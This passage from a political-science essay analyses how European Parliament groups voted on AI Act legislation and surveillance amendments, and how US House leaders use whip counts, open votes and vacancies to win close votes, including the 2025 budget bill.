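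| Patriots for Europe | – | – | 20 / 6 / 51 | 0.49 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations | – | – | 0 / 0 / 22 | 1.00 |

The S&D and the Greens were much less united in 2026 than in 2024, while the EPP was slightly more united. The most likely reason is the content of the laws. The omnibus delayed and trimmed an act that most S&D and Green members had voted for two years earlier, and some of them refused to support it.

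The index measures only unity. Europe of Sovereign Nations scored a perfect 1 because all 22 of its members who took part abstained on the omnibus. When a group votes in favour, the formula treats an abstention and a vote against as equally disloyal, although, compared with a vote in favour, an abstention reduces the group's side's margin by one and a vote against reduces it by two. The formula also leaves out members who didn't take part. If the 13 ECR members who supported the omnibus had been absent, the ECR would have scored 1 instead of 0.74.

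### Why 174 members abstained on the omnibus

The ECR, the Patriots and Europe of Sovereign Nations accounted for 135 of the 174 abstentions. Piotr Müller, a Polish ECR member, said during the debate that his group would abstain because the text did not go far enough in simplifying the rules or supporting AI development, according to Pisonero Hernández in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Patriots and Europe of Sovereign Nations made much the same criticism, as did Renew, though most Renew members voted for the law.

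The ECR had tabled its own amendments, but Parliament approved the negotiated text first and never voted on them. ECR members therefore had to choose between an omnibus they thought too timid and no omnibus. Without it, the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems would have started to apply seven weeks later, which the group particularly wanted to avoid. Abstaining let its members express their dissatisfaction without helping to defeat the omnibus.

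The Patriots went further and moved to reject the deal. They lost by 468 votes to 135, with 51 abstentions. Only 57 members voted against the law itself, so at least 78 of the 135 did not oppose it in that vote. Many of them probably wanted to express displeasure more than to stop the law, and some might well have voted for it if the result had been in doubt. A forecaster who counted all 174 abstainers as potential opponents would have badly underestimated the omnibus's potential support.

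The Greens and The Left objected to reopening the AI Act at all, but they liked one addition, a ban on "nudification" tools, which produce fake nude images of real people. That may be why nine Greens abstained and only two voted against.

Nationality mattered as well. French members cast 57 of the 174 abstentions, and only seven of the 73 French members who voted supported the law. After the 2024 election, France had about 35 seats in the three groups to the right of the EPP, so at least 20 or so of the French abstentions came from outside those groups. Only 39 members outside those groups abstained, so more than half of them were French, although only about one in nine members of the Parliament is French. Because this pattern runs through several groups, it looks more like national politics than a rebellion inside any one group.

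### What the recorded votes leave out

Researchers can compute the index only for roll calls, and for years Parliament recorded a vote by roll call only when somebody requested it. *Off the Record* (2006), by Clifford Carrubba and colleagues, compared recorded with unrecorded votes and found that the recorded ones were not a fair sample of Parliament's decisions.

The direction of the bias depends on why people ask for a roll call. Leaders who want to keep their own members in line might ask for one so that rebels cannot hide, and the published votes would then look more united than the rest. A group that wants to embarrass a divided rival would ask for one on the issues that split it, and the published votes would then understate cohesion.

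The second effect seems to have been larger. Since 2009 every final vote on legislation has required a roll call, and Yordanova and Mühlböck used that change to compare compulsory roll calls with requested ones. They found, as Papakostas and colleagues recount, that the older figures had understated cohesion because groups tended to request roll calls on contentious matters. Daniel Finke found that less united groups requested more of them, often so that national delegations could show voters at home their position.

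A group's cohesion on roll calls can differ greatly from its cohesion across all votes. Suppose a group scores 0.95 on 80 votes by show of hands and 0.75 on 20 contested roll calls. Its average across all 100 votes is 0.91, but anyone working from the published roll calls would report 0.75.

For more than a year from March 2020, MEPs voted remotely because of the pandemic, and Parliament recorded all those votes by roll call, including votes on amendments that would previously have passed on a show of hands. Participation also rose sharply. On 26 March 2020, in the first remote session, 688 of 705 members voted on suspending the rules for airport slots, and nobody voted against. Recording every vote removed the selection bias while it lasted, but the period is a poor test of how large that bias had been. Members were voting from home, often on emergency measures, and many who would normally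 have been absent took part. Any of these differences could also have changed measured cohesion.

None of this casts doubt on the AI figures above, since final votes are always roll calls. But Edoardo Bressanelli and colleagues found that the centrist groups were especially cohesive on laws settled in early trilogue deals, so an EPP score of 0.95 or 0.99 on a finished law is a bad guide to how the group's members, or its partners, will vote on a disputed amendment.

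### The surveillance amendments of June 2023

The AI Act's most contested votes came on 14 June 2023, when Parliament settled its negotiating mandate, nine months before the Act's adoption. HowTheyVote.eu's *Amendments* (2023) lists 28 roll calls that day on amendments and separate parts of the text, including several on the surveillance of public places.

The committees had already agreed a compromise that banned live facial recognition in public and let police run recorded footage through such systems only with a court's permission. On 11 May they adopted the whole report by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs ready to negotiate on artificial intelligence framework with EU Council*. The EPP had tried to allow live recognition but lost a separate committee vote on it.

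A week before the plenary vote, the EPP reopened the question. This surprised the other groups because the deal had already given the EPP the use of recorded footage, according to Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on ‘AI Act’, EPP lobbying*. The European Conservative's *Biometric Surveillance Ban Upheld as EU Parliament Adopts AI Act* reports that an agreement not to table new amendments had broken down beforehand. The EPP wanted to let police use live recognition to find missing people, prevent terrorist attacks and catch suspects wanted under a European arrest warrant. The Commission's original proposal had contained similar exceptions, so the EPP could present its amendment as a return to that proposal.

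Parliament rejected the proposed exceptions to the ban on live facial recognition. Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso's *MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces* reports that MEPs voted 335 to 235 to keep the full ban, and that an EPP recital (an explanatory paragraph in a law's preamble) defending the exceptions failed by 327 to 233. *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023), by the digital-rights network EDRi, puts the majorities on the biometric votes at between 38 and 94. The majority of 94 against the recital matches the top of that range, but the majority of 100 for keeping the ban is just outside it, so one of the two accounts is slightly wrong.

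The seat numbers limit how the groups could have split. In March 2024 the EPP, the ECR and Identity and Democracy together held 305 seats, while S&D, Renew, the Greens and The Left held 351. The balance was much the same in June 2023. About 88% of members took part in the votes that day. If attendance was even across the groups, roughly 269 members of the three right-wing groups were present, and at least 36 of them did not support the EPP's recital. Markus Buchheit of Germany's AfD, then in Identity and Democracy, opposed the exceptions and compared live recognition to surveillance by the Chinese Communist Party.

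Even a fully united right would have lost, by about 269 to 309, as long as the other four groups held together. To carry the recital, the EPP needed 48 of its opponents to change sides, about half of the Renew members likely to have been present. A switch on that scale was unlikely because Renew's co-rapporteur, Dragoş Tudorache, had negotiated the ban and defended it in the debate. The ban's survival in plenary was robust, although trilogue negotiators later added exceptions for police.

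A proposal to add automated behavioural surveillance to the list of bans failed on the same day by a smaller margin. This software scans crowds for suspicious conduct, and France was planning to use it at the 2024 Olympics. The proposal received 277 votes for and 306 against, with 38 abstentions, according to *Historic vote* (2023), a press release by Patrick Breyer, a Pirate Party MEP who supported the ban. EDRi gives the margin as 27 instead of 29.

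About 84 members did not vote. If they all had, at least 57 of them would have had to support the ban for it to pass. The chance of that is less than one in a thousand if each was equally likely to vote either way, so absence almost certainly did not decide the result. The ban would have passed by 292 to 291 if 15 opponents had switched sides. It would also have passed if 30 of the 38 abstainers had voted in favour.

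The vote that defeated the ban crossed left-right lines. About 269 members of the right were present and 306 members voted no, so at least 37 or so of the noes came from elsewhere. The committee bargain probably explains many of those votes, since honouring it meant opposing both the EPP's exceptions and the longer list of bans. Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position and confirm ban* quotes Brando Benifei, the S&D co-rapporteur, as saying after the vote that "the agreements must be respected". The plenary adopted the committees' text word for word.

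If that reading is correct, the fate of the behavioural ban depended more on the negotiations than on the vote. Members who voted against it in June out of group loyalty would have voted to keep it if its supporters had got it into the committee package in May.

### Two possible majorities since 2024

The 2024 election gave the EPP and the groups to its right a majority, when before they had been well short of half the seats. They first used it in September 2024, on a symbolic resolution about Venezuela, and people in Brussels still call this alliance the "Venezuela majority". According to CEPS, the EPP has since voted with the ECR and the Patriots on migration more often than with S&D or Renew.

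Suppose the EPP tabled the live-recognition amendment today, with 88% attendance, and the right-wing groups supported it at the same rate as they supported the recital in 2023. It would get about 288 votes, against about 300 if everyone else opposed it. The EPP would still be more likely to lose, but a single national delegation could overturn a margin of a dozen votes.

EUmatrix's *Coalition and legislative trends in the new, fragmented EP* (2025) covers the first 1,200 roll calls of the current term, up to April 2025. The EPP was on the winning side more often than any other group, just ahead of Renew, which had won most often in the previous term. On most subjects, including digital policy, the EPP still voted with the centre-left more often than with the right. EUmatrix thinks the EPP uses its alternative majority with the right mainly as leverage, turning to it when talks with the centre-left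 fail. If so, the number of votes won with the right understates that majority's effect, because S&D and Renew will sometimes make concessions to avoid being bypassed.

The most recent figures, for June 2026, come from the political scientist Nicolai von Ondarza, as reported by The Good Lobby (2026), a group that campaigns against cooperation with the far right. Of the 35 final votes that month, the EPP won all but one (97.1%) and S&D won all but five (85.7%), the widest gap he has recorded. Seven of the 35 passed only because of a far-right group's votes. One month is a small sample, but seven is a lot for a majority that many observers in 2024 treated as a technical possibility.

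The AI omnibus, which was not one of the seven, would have passed by 390 to 51 without any votes from the ECR, the Patriots or Europe of Sovereign Nations.

The majority formed by the EPP, S&D and Renew can withstand more dissent than the right-wing majority. With the seats of May 2026 and everyone voting, it could survive 37 of its 397 members switching sides, even if every other MEP opposed it. The right-wing majority could survive 18 of its 378 members doing so, and it contains the less disciplined groups. Papakostas and colleagues measured how far national parties strayed from their group in 221 roll calls up to July 2025, on a scale from 0 to 10. The middle half of the parties in the EPP, S&D and Renew fell within a band about 0.7 wide, compared with more than 1.1 in the ECR and the Patriots.

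That measure differs from the agreement index and scores an absence the same as an abstention, so a party with poor attendance can appear to have many rebels. Only ten of the 221 votes concerned technology, too few to conclude much about AI. But other methods give a similar ranking. EUmatrix also found the centre-left more cohesive than the right. In the 2014–2019 Parliament, *Cohesion and Coalition Formation in the European Parliament* (2016) found the EPP, S&D and the Greens about equally cohesive, using a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance.

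The right can win a vote if it is united on that subject, even if it is divided on others. In June 2026 it passed the Return Regulation, on deporting migrants, by 418 votes to 218. It is less clear whether the right would vote together on AI. The EPP voted for the omnibus, but most of the ECR and the Patriots abstained. The AfD's opposition to facial recognition in 2023 suggests that police powers could divide the right again.

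### How defectors beat the leadership on Mercosur

The EPP leadership lost a vote on the Mercosur trade agreement in January 2026 even though it could see beforehand that it might lose. Parliament voted by 334 to 324, with 11 abstentions, to refer the agreement to the Court of Justice, a step that would delay the agreement and might prevent it altogether.

The Left, the Greens and the far right could not have won alone. CEPS attributes the result partly to Polish and French members of the EPP who voted against their group. Farmers in both countries feared competition from South American beef and poultry, and both governments had opposed the agreement in the Council. A Polish EPP member's national party, government and many voters therefore opposed the group's position, and Hix and Faas would expect such a member to vote against the group.

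If five of the members who voted for the referral had voted against it, the count would have been 329 to 329 and the request would have failed. The Polish and French delegations together have almost 30 seats in the EPP, so the group's leadership did not need to win back most of its rebels.

About 50 members did not vote, which might have affected the result in this vote. Full attendance would have defeated the referral only if at least 30 of them opposed it. If each was equally likely to be on either side, the chance of that is roughly one in ten. The leadership had a better chance of defeating it by persuading five rebels, and had time to try. EUmatrix had pointed out in 2025 that a proposal from The Left to reject the agreement had only narrowly failed. The result could have gone either way, but anyone could have foreseen that the vote would be close and which delegations would decide it.

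An AI law could run into the same trouble if the group line conflicted with the interests of a powerful national industry or a government's police force. The coalition to watch for would again be one between the left and right of the chamber. For example, EUmatrix describes an ECR amendment on pharmaceutical industry transparency that failed by only 14 votes, with strong support from the Greens and The Left.

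### Whether seating changes votes

Besides the predictable pressure from parties and governments, MEPs may be influenced by whoever sits next to them. Nikolaj Harmon, Raymond Fisman and Emir Kamenica studied this in *Peer Effects in Legislative Voting* (2019). Several political groups seat their ordinary members in alphabetical order, so neighbours sit together almost by chance, because their surnames are similar rather than because they are friends or share opinions. Any extra agreement between them is therefore probably due to the seating.

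One study found that sitting next to each other made two members of the same group about 7% less likely to vote differently. The effect was stronger between women. Parliament meets in both Brussels and Strasbourg, with different seating plans, and members who had been neighbours in one continued to agree more often when they sat apart in the other. Neighbours therefore seem to have influenced each other's views, or at least learned whose judgement to trust, rather than merely copying the hand or screen next to them.

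The 7% reduction applies to a rate of disagreement that is already low. If 95% of a group follows the line and members decide independently, two colleagues will disagree on 9.5% of votes. Sitting together lowers that to about 8.8%, or one fewer disagreement in roughly 150 votes.

The effect also favours neither side, because a neighbour can talk a doubter into rebelling as easily as out of it. It makes members' votes less independent, which increases the random variation in the total. If only adjacent members influence each other, the variance of a group's vote rises by about 14% and the typical swing by about 7%, so a swing of ten votes becomes one of nearly eleven. Alphabetical seating might then decide an amendment that was already within a vote or two of a tie, but it could not have saved the behavioural-surveillance ban, which needed 15 members to switch sides.

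## How party leaders win close votes in Congress

Party leaders in Congress have more ways to win over a reluctant member than political group leaders in the European Parliament. They can rewrite a bill until shortly before the vote and ask the president to call the member. In the House, they also decide when the vote closes. A one-vote win in the House is therefore less likely to be luck than a one-vote win in the European Parliament.

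### How a whip operation works

Leaders start by finding out where their own members stand. The majority leader, usually after consulting the Speaker, asks the whip for a count on a question, such as whether members will support a bill. Each of the whip's deputies asks a list of colleagues and records their answers as yes, leaning yes, undecided, leaning no or no. By the mid-1990s, about 100 House Democrats and 70 House Republicans had some role in these counts.

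Leaders keep whip counts private because members would otherwise be less frank. Many old counts survive in retired leaders' papers. *Growing the Vote* (Evans, 2011) used about 30,000 pages of those papers to study how majority parties whipped the House between 1955 and 2002. In an average count from the years of Republican control at the end of that period, 74% of House Republicans answered yes or leaning yes, 11% were undecided, and 8% answered no or leaning no. The rest gave no usable answer.

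The table covers votes that divided the parties. The "base" is the number of majority-party members who answered yes or leaning yes, and the "pickup" is how many more voted with the leadership in the end.

| Average number of members | 1955–72 | 1973–82 | 1983–94 | 1997–2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 150 | 164 | 183 | 172 |
| Pickup | 36 | 34 | 28 | 31 |
| Support from the minority party | 31 | 29 | 25 | 22 |
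| Total | 217 | 226 | 236 | 225 |

In the last period, leaders were 24 votes short of 218, a majority of the full House, after counting the base and the minority's votes. They found 31 more. So even in a fairly disciplined party, leaders often lacked a majority for a contested bill a few days before the vote.

The whips then work through the undecided members, a step they call "clean-up". Between 1997 and 2002, Republicans near the political centre of the House were the most likely to be undecided. On bills that later passed without major changes, 23% of those closest to the centre were undecided when the whips asked, compared with 9% to 11% of those well to the right.

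A member might pretend to be undecided to get something. Evans doubts that this distorts the counts much, because whips deal with the same people every week and know their districts. And if a member will vote no without a concession, the whip needs to know that. Public threats are less reliable. Tim Burchett, a Tennessee Republican, held back his vote on the 2025 budget bill although he had mostly decided to support it. He told the Washington Examiner, in *How the Big Beautiful Bill became law* (2026), that this let him act as a "conduit" between the remaining holdouts and the leadership.

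That bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, cut taxes and spending through reconciliation. The House version also contained the state-law moratorium, which the Senate later removed. Every House Democrat opposed the bill, so Republican leaders needed nearly all of their own members' votes, and they won them largely through concessions.

According to a Washington Monthly review (2018) of his later book, Evans argues that whips should focus more on what each member wants to achieve than on how liberal or conservative the member is. The 2025 concessions fit that advice. Republicans from high-tax states wanted a larger deduction for state and local taxes, and leaders raised the cap on it from $10,000 to $40,000. Conservatives wanted deep cuts to Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, and got an earlier start for its new work requirements and a faster end to clean-energy tax credits.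 NOTUS, a Washington news site, reported that leaders refused their larger demands.

Ryan Zinke of Montana had said he would vote no if the bill sold public land. Leaders included land sales anyway, and Speaker Mike Johnson told colleagues he hoped Zinke was bluffing. When Zinke and several others held firm, Johnson removed the sales. The Washington Examiner raises the possibility that Johnson planned this from the start, since a member who has won one big concession would find it hard to ask for another. Nobody has confirmed this, and Johnson may not have planned that far ahead.

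Pressure from the president can persuade members to accept small concessions. Andy Harris, who chaired the conservative Freedom Caucus, told reporters less than 72 hours before the May vote that he was a "hard no". President Trump met the group on the Wednesday, and most of its members had dropped their opposition by that evening. Ralph Norman, one of them, explained that "the president has got a lot of power".

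If the numbers still fall short, leaders can decide not to hold the vote. Evans could classify the outcome of 1,027 questions on which majority leaders had counted votes:

| Outcome | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders won without major changes | 757 | 74% |
| Leaders won after major changes | 72 | 7% |
| Leaders withdrew the measure | 65 | 6% |
| Leaders lost | 133 | 13% |

Withdrawn measures never get a roll call, so studying only recorded votes overstates how often leaders win. Leaders lost outright on about 20% of these questions before 1983, but on 8% between 1995 and 2002.

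Leaders occasionally hold a vote they expect to lose. On 16 May 2025 Jodey Arrington, chairman of the House Budget Committee, put the budget bill to his committee knowing it would fail, because he wanted the objectors on record. Four conservatives voted no for policy reasons. Two days later, after more negotiation, the same four voted "present" and the committee approved the bill by 17 votes to 16.

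The last step is to keep the vote open. House rules set a minimum of 15 minutes for most recorded votes but no maximum. On the night of 2 July 2025, when the bill had come back from the Senate, a procedural vote stood at 207 to 217, with five Republicans against and eight yet to vote. Leaders needed ten of those 13 votes. (The Washington Examiner says they could lose only two Republicans, but with 432 members voting, they would still have won 217 to 215 after losing three.) They kept the vote open for seven hours and 23 minutes, while Trump made phone calls, and won 219 to 213.

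The minority party always complains when leaders hold a vote open to change the result, but it can do little about it. The Congressional Research Service found that very few disputes over House votes had led to an investigation. In 2007 the House banned holding a vote open solely to reverse the result. It dropped the ban in 2009, partly because nobody could prove what a presiding officer had intended.

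### Why leaders often win by a vote or two

To win an extra vote, leaders may have to change the bill or promise a favour, and a member who votes against the wishes of their district may lose the seat. Once leaders have a majority, they have good reason to let the members most at risk of losing their seats vote no.

Some members tell the whips that they would rather vote no but will vote yes if needed. In *Congressional Vote Options* (2003), David King and Richard Zeckhauser called such a promise a "vote option" because, like a financial option, its holder can use it or let it lapse. They predicted that leaders who hold these options will win by small margins and lose by large ones, and they found that pattern in the votes that *Congressional Quarterly* had picked as the most important of each year from 1975 to 2001.

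Suppose 432 members vote, so a bill needs 217 votes to pass. Leaders have 205 firm supporters, and another 20 members are undecided, each equally likely to vote either way. Unless other members have promised to vote yes if needed, leaders must win at least 12 of the undecided votes, which happens about 25% of the time.

Now suppose five other members have promised to vote yes if needed. Leaders watch the tally, call in as many of the five as they need and release the rest. They win 94% of the time, and in 81% of all cases they finish with exactly 217 votes, compared with 12% without the promises. If they are six or more votes short, the five can't save the bill, so leaders release them all and lose by at least ten.

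Party leaders would have had votes to spare in most of a long run of 217–215 wins, though someone who saw only the results might conclude that the bills had passed by luck.

Evans found direct evidence of such promises. The surviving whip counts contain 94 clear cases, more than two-thirds of them from the Republican majorities of 1997–2002. The 94 seem to be counts rather than individual members, because at least five members had made the promise on 23 of the Republican counts. A few counts listed more than a dozen such members. The true number must be higher, since most members promise late and by word of mouth, after the whips have stopped keeping written records.

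Evans's regression results also suggest that leaders stop looking for votes when they have enough. Among parties of the same size, one that started with ten more supporters ended with only about six more votes. Part of that shortfall is unavoidable, because a party that starts with more supporters has fewer members left to persuade.

King and Zeckhauser's pattern does not prove that reserve votes explain most narrow wins, because leaders who withdraw doubtful bills, or keep a vote open until they are ahead, will also have few narrow defeats. Leaders also do not always stop at the minimum they need. The average total in Evans's last period was 225, seven more than a majority of the full House. Still, all these methods make a narrow win in the House more likely to be deliberate than one would guess from the margin.

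### How much of party unity comes from pressure

Party leaders have influenced a member's vote only if the member would otherwise have voted differently. The political scientist Keith Krehbiel has argued for decades that members of a party may vote together because they agree with one another. In *Where's the Party?*, Krehbiel (1993) tested this idea on how the House of 1985–86 assigned members to committees and chose negotiators for talks with the Senate. He found that significant party effects were rare once he controlled for members' preferences.

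Snyder and Groseclose (1997), in *Estimating Party Influence on Congressional Roll-Call Voting*, tried to get round the problem by comparing lopsided votes with close ones. They assumed that leaders don't bother to press anyone when the result is certain, so votes that one side wins by more than about 65% to 35% should reveal what members really think. They used these votes to give each member an ideology score, *x*. Then, for each close vote, they estimated

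*v* = *α* + *βx* + *γR*

where *v* is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, and *R* is 1 for a Republican and 0 for a Democrat. The coefficient *γ* is the difference between a Republican and a Democrat with the same score. If *γ* is 0.3, the Republican is 30 percentage points more likely to vote yes, and Snyder and Groseclose attribute that gap to party pressure.

They found such gaps in nearly every Congress from 1871 to 1995. After the Second World War, party pressure in the House was especially common on procedural votes, including votes on rules. It was also common on budgets and taxes, rarer on moral and religious issues, and absent on gun control. An AI provision in a budget bill will therefore face much more party pressure than the same provision might in its own bill.

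Nolan McCarty, Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal objected that lopsided votes reveal little about moderates, because a vote can't separate a party's moderates from its hardliners if nearly all of them vote the same way. In *Estimating Party Influence on Roll Call Voting*, Snyder and Groseclose (2001) replied that voting is random enough for moderates to side with the extremes on some lopsided votes. Their data also included measures that needed a supermajority, for which an even split is a clear defeat and so counts as lopsided.

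Krehbiel raised a later objection that is harder to answer. *The Coefficient of Party Influence* (Krehbiel 2003) showed that *γ* can't isolate the influence of one party. A gap of 30 points could mean that Republican leaders raised their members' support by 30 points, that Democratic leaders lowered theirs by 30, or that each did half. If both parties' leaders wanted the bill and pressed their members equally hard, *γ* could be zero. The coefficient can suggest that parties matter, but a forecaster can't use it to work out how many votes the Speaker can gain.

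Whip counts are a more direct test of leaders' influence because they record what members said before most of the pressure began. In an earlier study described by Canen and colleagues, Barry Burden and Tammy Frisby compared 16 Democratic whip counts with the later votes and found that most members who switched had moved towards their leaders.

Canen, Kendall and Trebbi (*Unbundling Polarization*, 2018) applied the idea to every surviving House whip count from 1977 to 1986. They built a model in which leaders choose what to propose, whether to count votes and whom to press. They then used the changes between count and vote to estimate how far leaders could move a member. Party discipline accounted for about 40% of the gap between the parties' voting records, and disagreement over policy for the rest. They estimate that without party discipline, several major laws would have failed or lost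 much of their support, including President Reagan's 1981 tax cut.

That is good evidence that parties are more than groups of people who agree. The 40% figure is less certain. Discipline would look stronger than it was if some members changed from no to yes because leaders improved the bill, and weaker if some who expected to give in told the whips yes at the start.

In *Political Parties as Drivers of U.S. Polarization*, Canen, Kendall and Trebbi later put the share at about 65% for 2018. Evans's records of what members told their whips stop in 2002, so the 2018 estimate has to rely more on the model. The direction is plausible, but the exact figure deserves caution.

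Leaders may also have the most influence over members they seldom need to persuade. In *Who Heeds the Call of the Party in Congress?*, Minozzi and Volden found that ideological extremists in the House responded more to their party's call than moderates did between 1973 and 2006. Extremists usually represent safe districts and give up little by following the party, while moderates may gain votes at home by refusing. Minozzi and Volden accept that leaders sometimes seek the support of wavering moderates on a close vote, but think this accounts for little of the party's overall influence.

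The budget bill fits this account fairly well. The hardliners protested loudest but settled for little, while members from high-tax states, many with competitive seats, got the cap on the state and local tax deduction quadrupled. A forecaster who gave every public threat equal weight would have underestimated the bill's chances of passing.

### The 215–214 vote of 22 May 2025

The House passed the budget bill 215 to 214 just before 7 a.m. after sitting all night. All 212 Democrats voted no, and 215 of the 220 Republicans voted yes. The Washington Examiner's *The five House Republicans who didn’t vote for Trump’s ‘big, beautiful bill’* (2025) lists the other five. Thomas Massie and Warren Davidson voted no because of the deficit, Andy Harris voted "present", and Andrew Garbarino and David Schweikert missed the vote.

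Johnson said Garbarino had fallen asleep. Schweikert tried to vote but was just too late. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *N.Y. Rep. Andrew Garbarino slept through "big, beautiful bill" vote*, Garbarino said he was "moments away from the House floor" when the vote closed. Johnson joked that the real total was 217.

Three Democratic seats were vacant because Sylvester Turner of Texas and Raúl Grijalva of Arizona had died in March and Gerry Connolly of Virginia had died the day before the vote. Turner's seat was still empty partly because the governor of Texas had set the election to fill it for November, eight months after his death.

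The table shows how the result changes if some of these circumstances change and everyone else votes as they did.

| Circumstances | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual vote, with Harris "present" | 215 | 214 | Passes |
| Harris votes no | 215 | 215 | Fails |
| Connolly is alive and votes no | 215 | 215 | Fails |
| Garbarino and Schweikert vote yes | 217 | 214 | Passes |
| They vote yes and Harris votes no | 217 | 215 | Passes |
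| They vote yes and two vacant seats are filled | 217 | 216 | Passes |
| They vote yes and all three vacant seats are filled | 217 | 217 | Fails |
| The same, but Harris votes yes | 218 | 217 | Passes |

Harris was pivotal on the recorded numbers, since a no from him would have produced a tie. But leaders closed the vote while they were ahead and two supporters, Garbarino and Schweikert, were nearby. If Harris had voted no, leaders could have waited a few minutes for them and won 217 to 215. For the same reason, Connolly's death probably didn't decide the vote by itself.

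Filling all three vacancies could have changed the result. With every seat filled and everyone voting as they intended, the count would have been 217 to 217 and the bill would have failed. To pass it, leaders would have needed Harris, Davidson or Massie to vote yes.

Harris was the most likely to switch, and he might well have voted yes if his vote had decided the outcome. He said afterwards that he had "voted to move the bill along in the process for the president", which suggests he wasn't determined to stop it. Voting "present" let him show his dissatisfaction without blocking the bill, as it had for the four conservatives in the Budget Committee.

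The final vote in July supports this. The House Republican Cloakroom's *Vote Series III* (2025) records that the House accepted the Senate's version by 218 votes to 214. The same three seats were still vacant, but the bill would have passed 218 to 217 even if Democrats had filled them and voted no. Both Harris and Davidson voted yes that time. But the Senate had already removed the moratorium, so the July vote is better evidence of the leaders' ability to pass the budget than of support for the moratorium.

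Leaders would also have behaved differently long before 22 May if they had faced 215 Democrats. They knew how many votes they could lose and bargained accordingly. In March, Trump withdrew Elise Stefanik's nomination as ambassador to the United Nations because he didn't want to risk her House seat. With a smaller margin, Johnson might have offered Harris more, or been less willing to let Davidson vote no.

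But bargaining might not have been enough. When leaders need every remaining vote, each holdout can ask for more, and a concession to a conservative may lose a moderate. NOTUS reported that leaders rushed the vote because they feared the deal would collapse if members had longer to read it. They might also have won the last vote by dropping a provision another member disliked, possibly the moratorium.

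The vote on the morning of 22 May could have gone the other way, but a defeat would probably have delayed the budget bill without killing it. The Budget Committee had rejected the bill on a Friday and approved it two days later, and the whole Republican party wanted to prevent the tax increases due at the end of the year. It is much less certain that a later version would have included the moratorium, because few Republicans had made it a condition of their support.

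### Failed rule votes and discharge petitions

Johnson's leadership won nearly every important budget vote but lost several other votes in the same Congress, often on procedure. Leaders used to lose very few votes on rules, the resolutions that set the terms for debating a bill. Evans suggests that by the late 1990s members were so loyal on rules that whips usually didn't need to count votes beforehand. No rule failed between 2002 and June 2023, but small groups of Republicans have repeatedly defeated rules since then.

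In April 2025, the rebels defended proxy voting for new parents by defeating a rule. On 15 July, about a dozen Republicans helped defeat, by 223 votes to 196, a rule that would have brought three cryptocurrency bills to the floor. They wanted a firmer ban on a digital currency issued by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Trump met them that evening. The next day, leaders held a vote open for more than nine hours, longer than the budget vote, and won by 217 to 212 after promising to put the ban in the annual defence bill.

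The House then passed the most important of the three, the GENIUS Act on dollar-backed digital tokens, by 308 votes to 122. A dozen members had held up a bill that most of the House supported, but the final defence bill left out the ban they had won by doing so.

In February 2026, three Republican votes were enough to defeat, 217 to 214, a rule that would have blocked House votes on Trump's tariffs until the end of July. A day later, the House voted 219 to 211 to end the emergency he had declared to impose tariffs on Canada. Leaders could no longer prevent the vote, and some Republicans were unwilling to defend the tariffs on the record.

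Discharge petitions weaken leaders in a similar way. Members sign in public over weeks or months, so the Speaker can't win by picking a favourable time for the vote. A petition needs 218 signatures even when some seats are vacant, so vacancies help the Speaker. In autumn 2025 a petition to release the government's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein stalled at 217 signatures. Adelita Grijalva, who had won her late father's seat in September, had promised to sign, but Johnson did not swear her in for seven weeks. She signed on 12 November, and six days later the House passed the bill by 427 votes to 1.

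Only four Republicans had signed the petition, and the White House had pressed some of them not to support it. Yet almost all Republicans voted for the bill once leaders could no longer prevent a vote and Trump had dropped his opposition. The leaders' power had mostly been the ability to keep the bill off the floor. Before the petition succeeded, counting the Republicans who publicly supported it would have predicted the final vote very poorly.

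Four Republicans were again decisive in December, when they provided the last signatures a Democratic petition needed to force a House vote on extending health-insurance subsidies that were due to expire at the end of the month. The House passed the extension in January 2026 by 230 votes to 196, with 17 Republicans in favour. The Senate had already blocked a similar plan, which fell short of the 60 votes it needed, so defeating the House leadership was not enough to change the law.

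These revolts needed a very small majority, which the leaders of the House that meets in January 2027 will not have to work with.

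## When the rules count an absent member as a vote

A large majority protects House leaders against a few absences on most votes. It protects leaders less when the rules require a fixed number of votes, as the Senate's do for ending debate and the European Parliament's do at second reading. In July 2026 a law on scanning private messages survived under the European rule, although more MEPs voted to reject it than to keep it.

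### How a fixed threshold works

If a motion needs *T* votes and *V* members take part, the share who must support it is *T*/*V*. When all 720 MEPs take part, the 361 votes needed at second reading are barely more than half. At 85% attendance, 612 members take part and the required share is 59%. At 75% attendance it is 67%.

A threshold defined as a share of those voting doesn't rise this way. In the table, *F* is the number of votes for a motion and *A* is the number against.

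| Rule | Motion passes if | If one supporter stays away | If one opponent stays away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | *F* > *A* | Lead shrinks by one | Lead grows by one |
| Two-thirds of those voting (US House, fast-track bills) | *F* ≥ 2*A* | *F* − 2*A* falls by one | *F* − 2*A* rises by two |
| Senate, ending debate | *F* ≥ 60 | One vote further from 60 | No effect |
| European Parliament, amending or rejecting at second reading | *F* ≥ 361 (all seats filled) | One vote further from 361 | No effect |

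Under the House's two-thirds rule, a bill with 280 votes for and 140 against just passes. It would fail if one supporter were absent, and pass with two votes to spare if one opponent were. Under a fixed threshold, opponents of the motion don't have to attend, provided there is a quorum. All 43 senators who voted against taking up the data-centre bill in September could have been absent, and the 57 who voted in favour would still have been three votes short.

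A fixed threshold can also defeat a majority that would be safe under a simple-majority rule. If 380 MEPs support a measure, 340 oppose it and attendance is 85%, the supporters will almost never lose a simple-majority vote. But only about 323 of them will be present, give or take seven, so they have practically no chance of reaching a fixed threshold of 361. For an even chance at that attendance, a measure would need about 425 supporters among all 720 MEPs.

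In the Senate, attendance is higher and leaders can usually wait for a missing supporter. In February 2009, Democratic leaders held the vote on President Obama's stimulus bill open for about five hours while Sherrod Brown flew back from his mother's wake to cast the sixtieth vote. Absence therefore tends to delay the majority, which matters most near the end of a Congress because unfinished bills lapse when it ends.

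The 60-vote rule dates from 1975. Before that, ending debate took two-thirds of those voting, which is harder to reach than 60 votes when more than 90 senators vote and easier when fewer do. From January, Democrats will be four votes short of 60 even when everyone attends, and they will need one more Republican vote for each Democrat who is absent.

### What the message-scanning law allows

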